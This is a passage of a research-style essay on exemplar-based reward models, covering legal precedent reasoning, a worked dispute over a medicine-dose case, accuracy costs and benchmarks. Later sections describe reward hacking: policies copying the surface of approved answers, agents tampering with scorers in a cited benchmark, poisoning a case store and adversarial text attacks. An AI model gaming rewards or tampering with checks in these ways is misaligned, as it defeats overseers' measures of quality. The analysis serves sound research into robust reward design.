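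Proto-RSet should work for a prototype reward model with a frozen encoder, because the Bradley-Terry loss on a linear layer has the same mathematical form as the loss Proto-RSet was built for. Researchers do not seem to have tried this.

### Ways to argue about a case

An objector can accept a stored verdict but argue that the case does not apply to the new output, which lawyers call distinguishing the case. Overruling a case means deciding that it was wrong and should no longer count. An objector can also cite a counter-case, which resembles the new output at least as closely as the original case does but has the opposite verdict.

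*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that argues trade secret disputes. HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are features that strengthen or weaken one side. One dimension is how many outsiders a company told its secret. The more it told, the weaker its claim that a rival stole the secret. HYPO ranks the cases that share the most dimensions with the new dispute as the most relevant.

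HYPO argues in three steps. In one example, Crown Industries accuses a competitor of copying its power unit for automatic doors. HYPO first argues for the competitor by citing *Midland-Ross*, in which a company lost after revealing its secrets to outsiders. It then responds for Crown that the company in *Midland-Ross* told 100 outsiders, while Crown told only a few, and cites *Data General* as a counterexample, in which a company won despite telling 6,000. Finally, it replies for the competitor that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

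HYPO also suggests which changes to the facts would matter. If the outsiders in Crown's case had promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the most relevant case and Crown's position would be much stronger. An auditor could examine a reward score the same way, by looking for the smallest change to the response that would make a different case the most relevant.

A nearest-neighbour scorer compares two answers using a single similarity number and has no equivalent of HYPO's dimensions. To build arguments like HYPO's, reviewers would need to record which features mattered to each verdict.

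### When a past case settles a new one

The philosopher John Horty has developed formal accounts of when a precedent binds a later court. These accounts describe each case by its factors, each of which favours one side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarizes the simpler account, the result model, in which a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if it has every factor that supported that outcome and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

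Suppose reviewers rejected an answer that recommended a double dose and did not name the medicine, although it advised reading the leaflet. Under the result model, they must also reject an answer that has both faults and does not advise reading the leaflet, because the case against it is stronger. They can still approve an answer that recommends a double dose but names the medicine and advises reading the leaflet, because it has only one of the two faults.

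Horty's other account, the reason model, adds the reason for the decision to the precedent, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines as a set of facts, a reason and an outcome. If the reviewers gave the double dose as their reason, they ranked that fault above the benefit of mentioning the leaflet. They must then reject the answer that names the medicine too, unless naming the medicine counts as a new factor for approval, because they have already ranked the fault above everything else in the answer's favour. They could likewise distinguish an answer that said the patient's doctor had approved the double dose.

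A recorded reason therefore makes a case apply more widely and lets other people check how widely it applies. Horty (2025) develops this account in a book on precedent. The abstract of Horty's earlier paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece.

This approach can reveal contradictions between decisions. If reviewers later approve an answer whose only merit is mentioning the leaflet and whose only fault is the double dose, they reverse their earlier ranking. Software could flag the conflict and prompt them to overrule one of the decisions, whereas a nearest-neighbour scorer would average the two verdicts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* shows that considerations beyond the facts can also settle conflicts, such as when a decision was made and who had the authority to make it.

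### One dispute from objection to ruling

Suppose the output that scored 0.74 is an answer to an adult who missed a morning blood-pressure tablet and named it. The policy advised taking the tablet now unless the next one was nearly due. Cases A and B are approved answers to similar questions. Case C is a rejected answer to a parent whose child missed a dose of an unnamed medicine. Case D is a vague answer about vitamins.

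A pharmacist objects that C does not apply because it concerned a child. A second reviewer replies that, according to the recorded reason, the answer in C was rejected for failing to ask which medicine the child was taking, not because of the child's age. The reviewer also cites case F, in which an answer to an adult was rejected for the same fault. The pharmacist responds that this user, unlike those in C and F, had named the medicine, so the policy did not need to ask.

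A third reviewer, who has the authority to rule, accepts this last argument. The scorer replaces C with D, and the score rises to (1.8 + 0.8 − 0.25) / 2.2, or 1.07. Using only the two remaining cases would have given 1.53, so the developer should decide whether to replace removed cases before anyone knows whom the choice will favour.

The dispute leaves a record like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
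| Original score | 0.74, from cases A, B and C |
| Objection | C concerned a child and this user is an adult |
| Reply | The reason in C was a failure to ask about the medicine, as in F |
| Rebuttal | This user had already named the medicine |
| Ruling | C does not apply when the user names the medicine |
| Status of C | Verdict unchanged |
| New score | 1.07, from cases A, B and D |
| Responsibility | Names of the three reviewers and the date |

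The argument improved the ruling, because if the third reviewer had accepted the original objection, C would have stopped counting against answers to adults who had not named their medicine. Those answers might have the fault C was meant to catch. The software can now find the other outputs scored using C and ask a person or a language model whether the user had named the medicine.

The pharmacist could instead have argued that C was wrong even for the child. Correcting its verdict to +0.5 would have given the score of 1.26 in the first table and changed the score of every other output that uses C. The pharmacist could also have added an approved answer as a counter-case. With a verdict of +2.0 and a similarity of 0.95, it would have replaced C in the calculation and raised the score to 1.70, but without settling how C should be interpreted.

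None of these remedies reverses past training. If the policy learned from the score of 0.74, the new score affects only later training, unless the developer goes back to an earlier version of the policy.

### Who writes the cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose choosing cases through a process that involves experts, a language model and the public. They tried parts of it on requests for legal advice, with funding from OpenAI.

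The study began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate. The options were a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer and a follow-up question. The experts also named the facts that affected their judgment. For a question from a mobile game company about its legal strategy, these included where the company operated, whether children played its games and what data it collected.

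GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question by changing one of these facts at a time. In one version, the game company's advertisers collect no data, and in another, they collect data and share it with the company. These variations could help a reward model because they show where a small change in the facts should change the verdict.

In the last stage, members of the public rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm the person asking or others. They can also correct unrealistic questions. Feng and colleagues note that a question makes a poor precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view on it. They plan to add new cases when users ask questions unlike any in the collection. They had not yet decided how many judgments would be enough.

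A developer could store each question, response and average rating as an exemplar. Ratings from the public would be more useful for judging whether a chatbot should give specific legal advice at all than for checking the advice itself, because a member of the public may not notice that it cites the wrong law.

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher who later began working with this team, examines its approach in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. Caputo thinks cases can give content to words like "fair" and help people agree on an outcome when they disagree about the principle behind it. But any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, a point Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A collection of verdicts does not determine which similarities should count.

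In the Case Repositories process, experts name the facts to vary, which largely determines which differences the public can judge. If no expert mentions a user's income, the collection will contain no pairs that differ only in income, and the public will have no chance to say whether income matters. Caputo proposes that the public choose principles first and that a language model then write cases to illustrate them. People would then judge whether each case fits the principle. Caputo also wants the public to deliberate about which similarities count.

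Law is a better source of procedures than of evidence that those procedures lead to good decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that scholars disagree about why precedents should carry weight, and even about whether they rationally should. Courts also have safeguards that would have to be built into a case store. Parties to a lawsuit can argue their side and appeal, and Caputo points out that a legislature can pass a law to override how courts have extended precedents.

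### Conflict, hidden power and reviewers' time

Reviewers will sometimes reach opposite verdicts on nearly identical answers, which may be because one of them made a mistake or because they have different values. If two cases are equally similar to a new answer and have verdicts of +2 and −2, their average is zero, the same as for two cases that everyone found mediocre. A scorer should therefore report the spread of the verdicts as well as their average. If the disagreement is between groups of reviewers, the developer has to decide whose verdicts the reward model should use.

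Whoever controls the store can also change a score by adding cases, without altering any existing verdict. Suppose someone adds three copies of an approved answer to the store in the 0.74 example, each with a verdict of +2.0 and a similarity of 0.95. The copies become the three nearest cases, and the score rises to 2.0. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that malicious users could corrupt a network through the same feedback meant to repair it, and they recommend limiting access to trusted people. That protects the model but shuts out many of the people who might have reason to object. A compromise would be to let anyone file an objection, have a smaller group rule on it, and publish the rulings along with every addition and deletion.

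Reviewers' time may be the tightest limit. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, participants took 33.6 minutes on average to correct the classifier, or about 25 seconds for each prototype they removed, and they only had to look for coloured squares. If a medical answer takes three minutes to judge, reading a store of 10,000 cases once would take 500 hours. If people dispute one in a thousand of a million scores, and each dispute takes three reviewers 20 minutes each, the disputes would take 1,000 hours of reviewers' time. General rulings reduce this time because one ruling can settle many similar objections. Reviewers could also start with the cases that affect the most scores.

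### Editing written rules instead

A developer could avoid much of this work by giving a language model a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring responses. A two-page rubric is much easier to read and debate than 10,000 cases, and it is also easier to change. If a new policy reverses the verdict on a fifth of the cases, reviewers have to relabel 2,000 of them, while the author of a rubric may need to change only one sentence.

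But the sentence's effect depends on how the language model interprets it. Caputo discusses this problem for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity detected harmful responses better than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave the developers finer control over particular behaviours. The researchers acknowledged that a principle as general as the good of humanity is left to the model's interpretation, which depends on the training data in ways that are hard to trace.

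The effects of editing a written rule are hard to predict. Changing "discourage unsafe doses" to "reject unsafe doses" might affect answers about alcohol or vitamins, and nobody can list the affected scores without running the model again. With a nearest-neighbour scorer, an editor can list them from the log of neighbours. Chen and Zhang found that past decisions usually guided people and language models better than written rules did, although the design of their test favoured past decisions. Researchers do not seem to have compared editing rules with editing cases on a reward model.

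Rules and cases may be less different than they appear. The ruling in the medicine dispute, that C does not apply when the user names the medicine, is itself a small written rule. Horty proved that two accounts of precedent allow the same decisions. In the first, later courts may narrow earlier courts' rules as long as the new versions still fit the old outcomes. In the second, later courts must respect how earlier courts ranked the reasons.

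Caputo recommends combining written principles with human decisions that illustrate them. A developer could do this by linking each line of a rubric to the cases that show what it means. Before adopting new wording, the developer would rescore all the stored cases with it and list every verdict that changed. Reviewers would then read only those cases and decide whether to accept each new verdict or rewrite the rule.

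## What exemplar-based scoring costs in accuracy

An exemplar-based reward model can have four disadvantages compared with an ordinary one. It may be less accurate even when it learns from the same data. It may need many more cases to cover everything a policy could write. Each score may take longer to compute, and people have to judge the cases and keep them up to date. Researchers have carefully measured the loss of accuracy only for image classifiers.

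### Bird classifiers with and without prototypes

A fair test compares the same backbone (the network that serves as the encoder) with and without a prototype layer, on pictures prepared in the same way. Chen and colleagues ran this test for ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, the standard dataset of 200 bird species, using six backbones and photographs cropped to the bird. Two designs from 2026 allow the same comparison. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, freeze a trained classifier and replace its last layer with prototypes, while *OPAL* trains each backbone both ways. The table gives all of the ProtoQuant results and a selection of the others:

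| Design | Backbone | Without prototypes | With prototypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | −2.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | −0.8 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0 |
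| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% | +8.2 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% | +1.4 |

The comparison within each row is fair, but rows from different studies are not comparable. Cropping affects accuracy more than using prototypes does. Three of the ProtoPNets scored 4 to 6 points lower when Chen and colleagues used whole photographs instead of cropped ones.

ProtoPNet gained accuracy on the two VGG backbones, which were the weakest, and lost up to 3.5 points on the other four. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which studies classifiers that combine images with genetic data, also found that prototypes raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 network, from 70.1% to 72.4%, but lowered that of a DenseNet-161, from 84.0% to 80.5%.

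OPAL's large gains mostly reflect its low baselines. A plain ResNet-50 scores 72.6% on the birds in OPAL's tests, 78.3% in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) and 84.5% in ProtoQuant's tests. OPAL's plain networks were probably not trained to their full potential, since the two larger ConvNeXt models did worse than the smallest one. The choice of baseline can determine whether a design appears to lose accuracy. OPAL and ProtoQuant both list PIP-Net at 84.3% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is 0.1 points above OPAL's plain network but 4.1 points below ProtoQuant's. OPAL's results also can't show how much accuracy is lost by using exemplars, because its prototypes are directions that the developers fix before training, with no real pictures behind them.

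ProtoQuant gives the cleanest recent comparison, and it loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it lost between 0.6 and 3.0 points. But its prototypes are learned vectors that lie among clusters of similar patches, and no projection step replaces them with real patches. It also needs many prototypes to reach full accuracy. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important prototypes for each species, accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny fell to 67.2%. Further training raised it to 86.1%, 2.3 points below the plain network. The 2.3-point loss is more relevant to auditing, because an auditor would want the short list.

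Among designs that use projection, ProtoViT scores 85.4% with DeiT-Small, 1.5 points below the plain DeiT-Small in ProtoQuant, although the two figures come from separate training runs. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.7% for a new design with DenseNet-161 and 2,000 prototypes. Chen and colleagues got 80.1% on the same backbone with prototypes and 82.2% without them, but the two studies differ.

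The gap has therefore narrowed to about two points or less on birds, but it has not clearly closed for prototypes that are real examples. Published figures may be too high. When *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* retrained several designs on its own data splits, ProtoPNet reached only 70.2% and PIP-Net 74.0%.

### Why neighbours need so many cases

A prototype network learns from all its training pictures, though it displays only a few of them. A nearest-neighbour scorer uses only the cases close to the output it is scoring, so its accuracy depends on how densely the cases cover the space of possible outputs.

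Its error has two sources. Reviewers' verdicts are noisy, and averaging k of them divides that part of the squared error by k. The neighbours also differ from the new output, and the farther away they are, the more their correct verdicts can differ from its own. Suppose the correct verdict changes smoothly, by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. If n cases are spread over d dimensions, the k nearest lie within a distance proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), so

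squared error ≈ A/k + B · (k/n)^(2/d)

where A depends on the noise and B on how quickly verdicts change. A larger k reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is a k that grows in proportion to n^(2/(2+d)), and the squared error then falls in proportion to

n^(−2/(2+d))

Halving the error in d dimensions therefore takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many cases. That is 4 times as many in 2 dimensions, 64 in 10 and 2,048 in 20. A developer with 5,000 cases would need 20,000 in 2 dimensions and more than 10 million in 20.

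Near neighbours become scarce as dimensions are added. If cases are spread evenly through a square, a smaller square that holds 1% of them has sides a tenth as long. In 20 dimensions, a cube that holds 1% of the cases has sides 79% as long as those of the whole space. The nearest cases may then have little in common with the new output.

No method that assumes only smoothness can beat this rate. An ordinary reward model's last layer makes the much stronger assumption that the score is a weighted sum of the encoder's features. If that is true, doubling the data roughly halves the squared error caused by having too few examples, whatever the number of features. Otherwise, some error will remain however much data the developer collects, whereas scores based on neighbours would eventually converge to the correct ones.

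### How a good encoder reduces the need for data

The d in the formula is the number of directions in which outputs vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. Embeddings with 2,048 entries may lie close to a surface with only a few dozen dimensions. A good encoder also places outputs that deserve similar verdicts close together, so even fairly distant neighbours are informative.

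Taken to the extreme, this defeats the purpose of the exemplars. Suppose the encoder is an ordinary reward model and the embedding is just its score. The embedding then has one dimension, so halving the error takes only 2.8 times as many cases. But the neighbours of an answer about insulin would be whatever else received the same score, perhaps a poem and some tax advice. The scorer would be about as accurate as the reward model, but its cases would not explain why an answer received its score.

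Real encoders fall somewhere in between, but they too do part of the scoring before the input is compared with any case. In ProtoQuant, changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Tiny raised accuracy on birds by 5.1 points, more than using prototypes lowered it on either backbone. The encoder's contribution is probably also why the bird classifier that Baniecki and Biecek fitted with car prototypes kept nearly all its accuracy.

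In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues compared small models trained on fixed embeddings with reward models made from whole language models, varying the quality and number of preference labels. When about 45% of the labels were wrong, the small models did as well or better. They also performed well with few labels. On helpfulness, the two-billion-parameter language model benefited more from better and more plentiful labels. A fixed encoder may therefore lose little accuracy until a developer has a lot of good data. The small models were trained networks and decision trees, so the results don't show how well a nearest-neighbour scorer would do with the same embeddings.

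### Computing time and reviewers' time

Searching a case store takes much less computation than running the encoder. An exact search through 100,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers takes about 200 million multiplications. A language model with two billion parameters needs roughly a trillion to read a 500-token answer, about 5,000 times as many. A nearest-neighbour scorer that uses a reward model's own encoder would therefore take about as long as the reward model.

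Exemplar-based scoring could even be faster. Sun and colleagues point out that a language model already produces embeddings as it writes, so a scorer could reuse them. In their timing test, training and evaluating a small network on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while a two-billion-parameter reward model took 79 minutes on a GPU. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model changes, so its stored embeddings would go out of date.

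Designs that ask a language model to rule on each retrieved case, such as Chen and Zhang's, are much slower.

Human labour is likely to be the largest expense, and it grows with the number of cases required. At three minutes per answer, judging the 10 million cases needed to halve the error in 20 dimensions would take more than 500,000 hours. A language model could supply the judgments instead, but an auditor would then be reading another model's judgments rather than people's. Prototypes reduce the number of cases people have to read, but not the number of judgments needed for training.

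### Reward models on current benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model must score the one good response above three others, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth area uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

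| Reward model | How it computes the score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Ordinary | 84.1 |
| SARM, 4 billion | Weighted sum of learned features | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8 billion | Ordinary | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | Weighted sum of rated qualities | 66.5 |

None of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list is exemplar-based, and no one seems to have published a score for an exemplar-based reward model on this benchmark. The closest evidence comes from Proto-RM, which made small gains over an ordinary model on three older datasets, but its prototypes are not real responses.

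The interpretable models in the table show what other kinds of transparency cost. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 ratings for each response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. Most of the ratings tended to rise with length, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

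score = sum of (weight given to rating i) × (rating i − λᵢ × verbosity)

Each λ is chosen so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity. An auditor can see that a response scored well mainly for correctness, but can't see how the networks produced the ratings or the weights.

On the first version of RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its encoder. ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets of detailed ratings and ten of preference pairs, so its higher score doesn't prove that interpretability improves accuracy. ArmoRM topped the leaderboard at its release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), but by September 2025 it had fallen to 24th in the ranking reproduced in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

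SARM, described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), needs only ordinary preference pairs. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They then discard the upper half of the language model and compute the score as a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o describes each feature after reading texts that activate it. One feature with a negative weight responds to harmful advice, such as how to delete evidence of a hack.

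SARM and Skywork-Reward v0.2 were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, so comparing them is reasonably fair. SARM scored two points higher with about half the parameters. But an earlier version of the Skywork model scored 73.1, so the safer conclusion is that SARM matches ordinary models of its generation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, which suggests that the trained features contribute to its accuracy.

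SARM's explanations are less clear-cut than its accuracy results. With the larger language model, up to 192 features can contribute to one score. GPT-4o's descriptions of features are also imprecise. It called one feature derogatory and offensive, but the texts associated with that feature include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on living frugally under an alias.

Laguna and colleagues tested their concept-based reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. With selective labelling, the model learned concepts faster without losing accuracy on preferences. That result can't be placed in the table, but it addresses the expense of labelling, which Zhang and colleagues consider a major weakness of models like ArmoRM.

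Skywork-Reward-V2 scores about ten points higher than SARM, but it was trained on millions of preference pairs, so most of its lead probably comes from data. Its results on RM-Bench, where surface cues can mislead a scorer, also suggest this. *Patterning in Practice* reports that an older Skywork model with eight billion parameters scored 49.3% on the hard items, while the best V2 model of the same size scored 93.5%. On this test, better training removed most of the style bias from an opaque scorer, and style bias is one of the main reasons to want an auditable one.

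### What benchmark accuracy says about the trained policy

A reward model that loses a few points on a benchmark may still train an equally good policy. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests, and training raised it to about 60 with any reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, as long as the reward model and the policy had similar origins. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different language model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between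 the top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained.

Benchmarks use fixed responses, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones. Accuracy also counts only which response scores higher, while training depends on the size of the gap too. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy's odds of giving one response rather than another are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148, but a gap of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.6. Two scorers could therefore rank every pair correctly and still train very different policies. Exemplar-based scorers average many verdicts, which pulls scores towards the middle and narrows the gaps. A developer could compensate by lowering β, but only if the averaging shrinks all the gaps by about the same proportion.

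Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found an even weaker connection for reward models fitted to individual users. They left the policy unchanged, but at each step they added the reward to the policy's score for each candidate token and picked the token with the highest total. They measured how often this combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the other one. On a dataset of summaries, the ranking of methods by this measure correlated only weakly with their ranking by reward-model accuracy (rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order).

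Another test compared the policy's titles for research papers with the researchers' own. One reward model chose the right title in 85.0% of pairs and another in 65.6%. When each guided a seven-billion-parameter policy, the resulting titles overlapped almost equally with the real ones, scoring 45.96 and 45.97 on a measure of shared words, compared with 45.46 without a reward model. Yet the more accurate reward model scored the titles it had helped produce above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. ALEC's win rates deserve caution because they also come from the reward models that filled its memory.

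Putting the user's most relevant past choices directly into the policy's prompt gave the best results, raising the score to 48.90. This helped more than any reward model did, but only with the larger policies. A half-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse with the retrieved examples than with no help.

Rezk and colleagues used very small reward models and steered the policy one token at a time, so their correlations may not apply to reinforcement learning with a large reward model. To learn how much worse a policy gets with exemplar-based scoring in practice, a developer would have to train the same policy twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with an exemplar-based scorer that uses the same encoder and data, and have people compare the results.

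## What happens when a model is trained to raise an exemplar-based reward

A reward model can rank existing answers well and still be a poor guide for training, because training favours new answers that the reward model scores too highly. Early in training, the reward and the true quality of the answers usually rise together. If training continues, the reward often keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

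Most of the evidence comes from ordinary reward models and language models used as judges. There is less evidence on exemplar-based scorers, and it comes mainly from simulated robots and from attacks on text classifiers with prototype layers.

### How reward and quality come apart

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third only 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the third answer has this feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

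The table shows the ideal policy for two strengths of the KL penalty, β. A smaller β lets training push harder:

| Stage | Chance of the third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With β at 0.1, training mostly moves the policy from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. With β at 0.02, the policy settles on the third answer. A benchmark built from the original policy's answers would rarely include it, so the reward model would have looked sound.

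### Over-optimization in practice

In the best-known measurements, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2022 that true quality eventually fell as training pushed harder to raise a reward model's score. They measured "true" quality with a fixed reward model that stood in for people, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

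*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of conditions under which quality, instead of rising and then falling, improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, the error does no harm because the ranking stays the same.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is especially relevant to auditing because the reward it used was readable. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate set of medical questions and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers.

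Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell much more on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the cheap judge's rose. The criteria were readable throughout training, but this did not prevent the decline.

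Current models also exploit flawed scoring when they carry out tasks. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that puts 20 models through 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the other results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. The margins of error are wide, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates describe finished agents, so they don't measure how easily a policy in training could exploit a particular reward model.

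### Imitating the surface of a well-scored case

The easiest way to resemble an approved answer is to copy its tone, length and layout without whatever made reviewers approve it.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with an exemplar-based reward. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

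*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a similar result from a system that rewrites prompts instead of training a model. One rewrite raised a measure of agreement between the stated and expected reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Neither study used exemplars, but a case store could make this kind of imitation easy. In the made-up medicine example, the encoder responded much more to an answer's style than to its advice, so a policy would earn far more reward by copying the style of approved answers than by getting the dose right. Surface features may also account for much of what policies learn from ordinary reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which developers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of such features, often with little loss in the trained policy's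 performance.

An auditor who compares the new answer with the stored one has a fair chance of noticing that the substance is missing. But a training run can involve a million scores, and people will check very few of them.

### Landing near a case without sharing its merit

A policy may also find text that the encoder places close to an approved case even though a person would see little resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues produced such false matches in bird classifiers with invisible changes to the pixels. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence for text in *Robust Text Classification*, where they attacked classifiers with and without a prototype layer.

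The experiments used three encoders and three tasks: sorting news by topic, sorting encyclopedia articles by category, and judging whether film reviews were positive. Five automatic attacks, designed to preserve the meaning of the text, changed words or letters until the classifier made a mistake. The table shows the success rate of one attack, TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary classifier and the second is for the version with prototypes.

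| Encoder | News | Encyclopedia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 76.5% / 62.2% | 71.9% / 45.5% | 100.0% / 73.1% |
| BERT | 88.8% / 70.5% | 61.3% / 41.0% | 99.9% / 79.8% |
| ELECTRA | 87.9% / 70.2% | 75.3% / 35.6% | 99.3% / 78.0% |

Adding prototypes reduced the attacks' success rate in all 45 combinations of encoder, attack and task. This required changing only the architecture, but TextFooler still succeeded most of the time on news and film reviews. Training the ordinary classifiers on altered texts generally helped more than adding prototypes did, although it requires extra data.

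The attacks had no access to the classifier's internals and worked by repeatedly trying changes. A reinforcement learning policy is in much the same position, except that it gets far more attempts and can rewrite the whole answer. But an attack only has to change how one text is classified, so the results don't show how far a policy could raise a numerical reward.

The classifiers were less robust when they had few prototypes and when training pulled texts tightly around the prototypes. Both choices help auditors, however, because fewer prototypes leave less to read and tight clusters keep projection from moving the prototypes far. A developer who makes these choices may therefore make the scorer easier to fool, and would need to measure its robustness again afterward.

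### Drifting where no case is near

In the example with a score of 0.74, the three cases have verdicts of +2.0, +1.0 and −1.5 and similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose the policy changes its answer so much that all three similarities shrink tenfold, to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06. Three scoring rules respond differently:

| Scoring rule | Original answer | After the tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.7 / 2.3 = 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.23 = 0.74 |
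| Sum without dividing | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Average with a fixed extra case | 1.2 / 2.8 = 0.43 | −0.33 / 0.73 = −0.45 |

The weighted average doesn't change, so nothing in the reward discourages the policy from leaving the region that the cases cover. A KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the starting model, but the starting model may itself give answers unlike anything in the store. (ALEC's fallback doesn't solve this either, since it ignores distance.)

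Leaving out the division lowers the score of a good answer as it moves away from the stored cases, which seems right, but it raises the score of a poor one. If the three verdicts had the opposite signs, the sum would be −1.7 near the cases and −0.17 far from them. A policy could then raise the reward for a dangerous answer by 1.53 by wording it so strangely that no rejected case matched. The sum also grows with the number of favourable cases nearby, so training pushes the policy towards crowded parts of the store.

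The third rule adds an imaginary case to every calculation, with a verdict of −1.0 and a fixed similarity of 0.5. This case has a modest effect on answers near real cases but dominates far from them, where the score approaches −1.0. If the signs of the real verdicts were reversed, the score would be −0.79 near the cases and −0.92 far away, so strange wording would no longer raise the score. An answer could still gain by moving away from the real cases if its average over those cases alone were below −1.0. Setting the imaginary verdict as low as the worst verdict in the store would remove that incentive.

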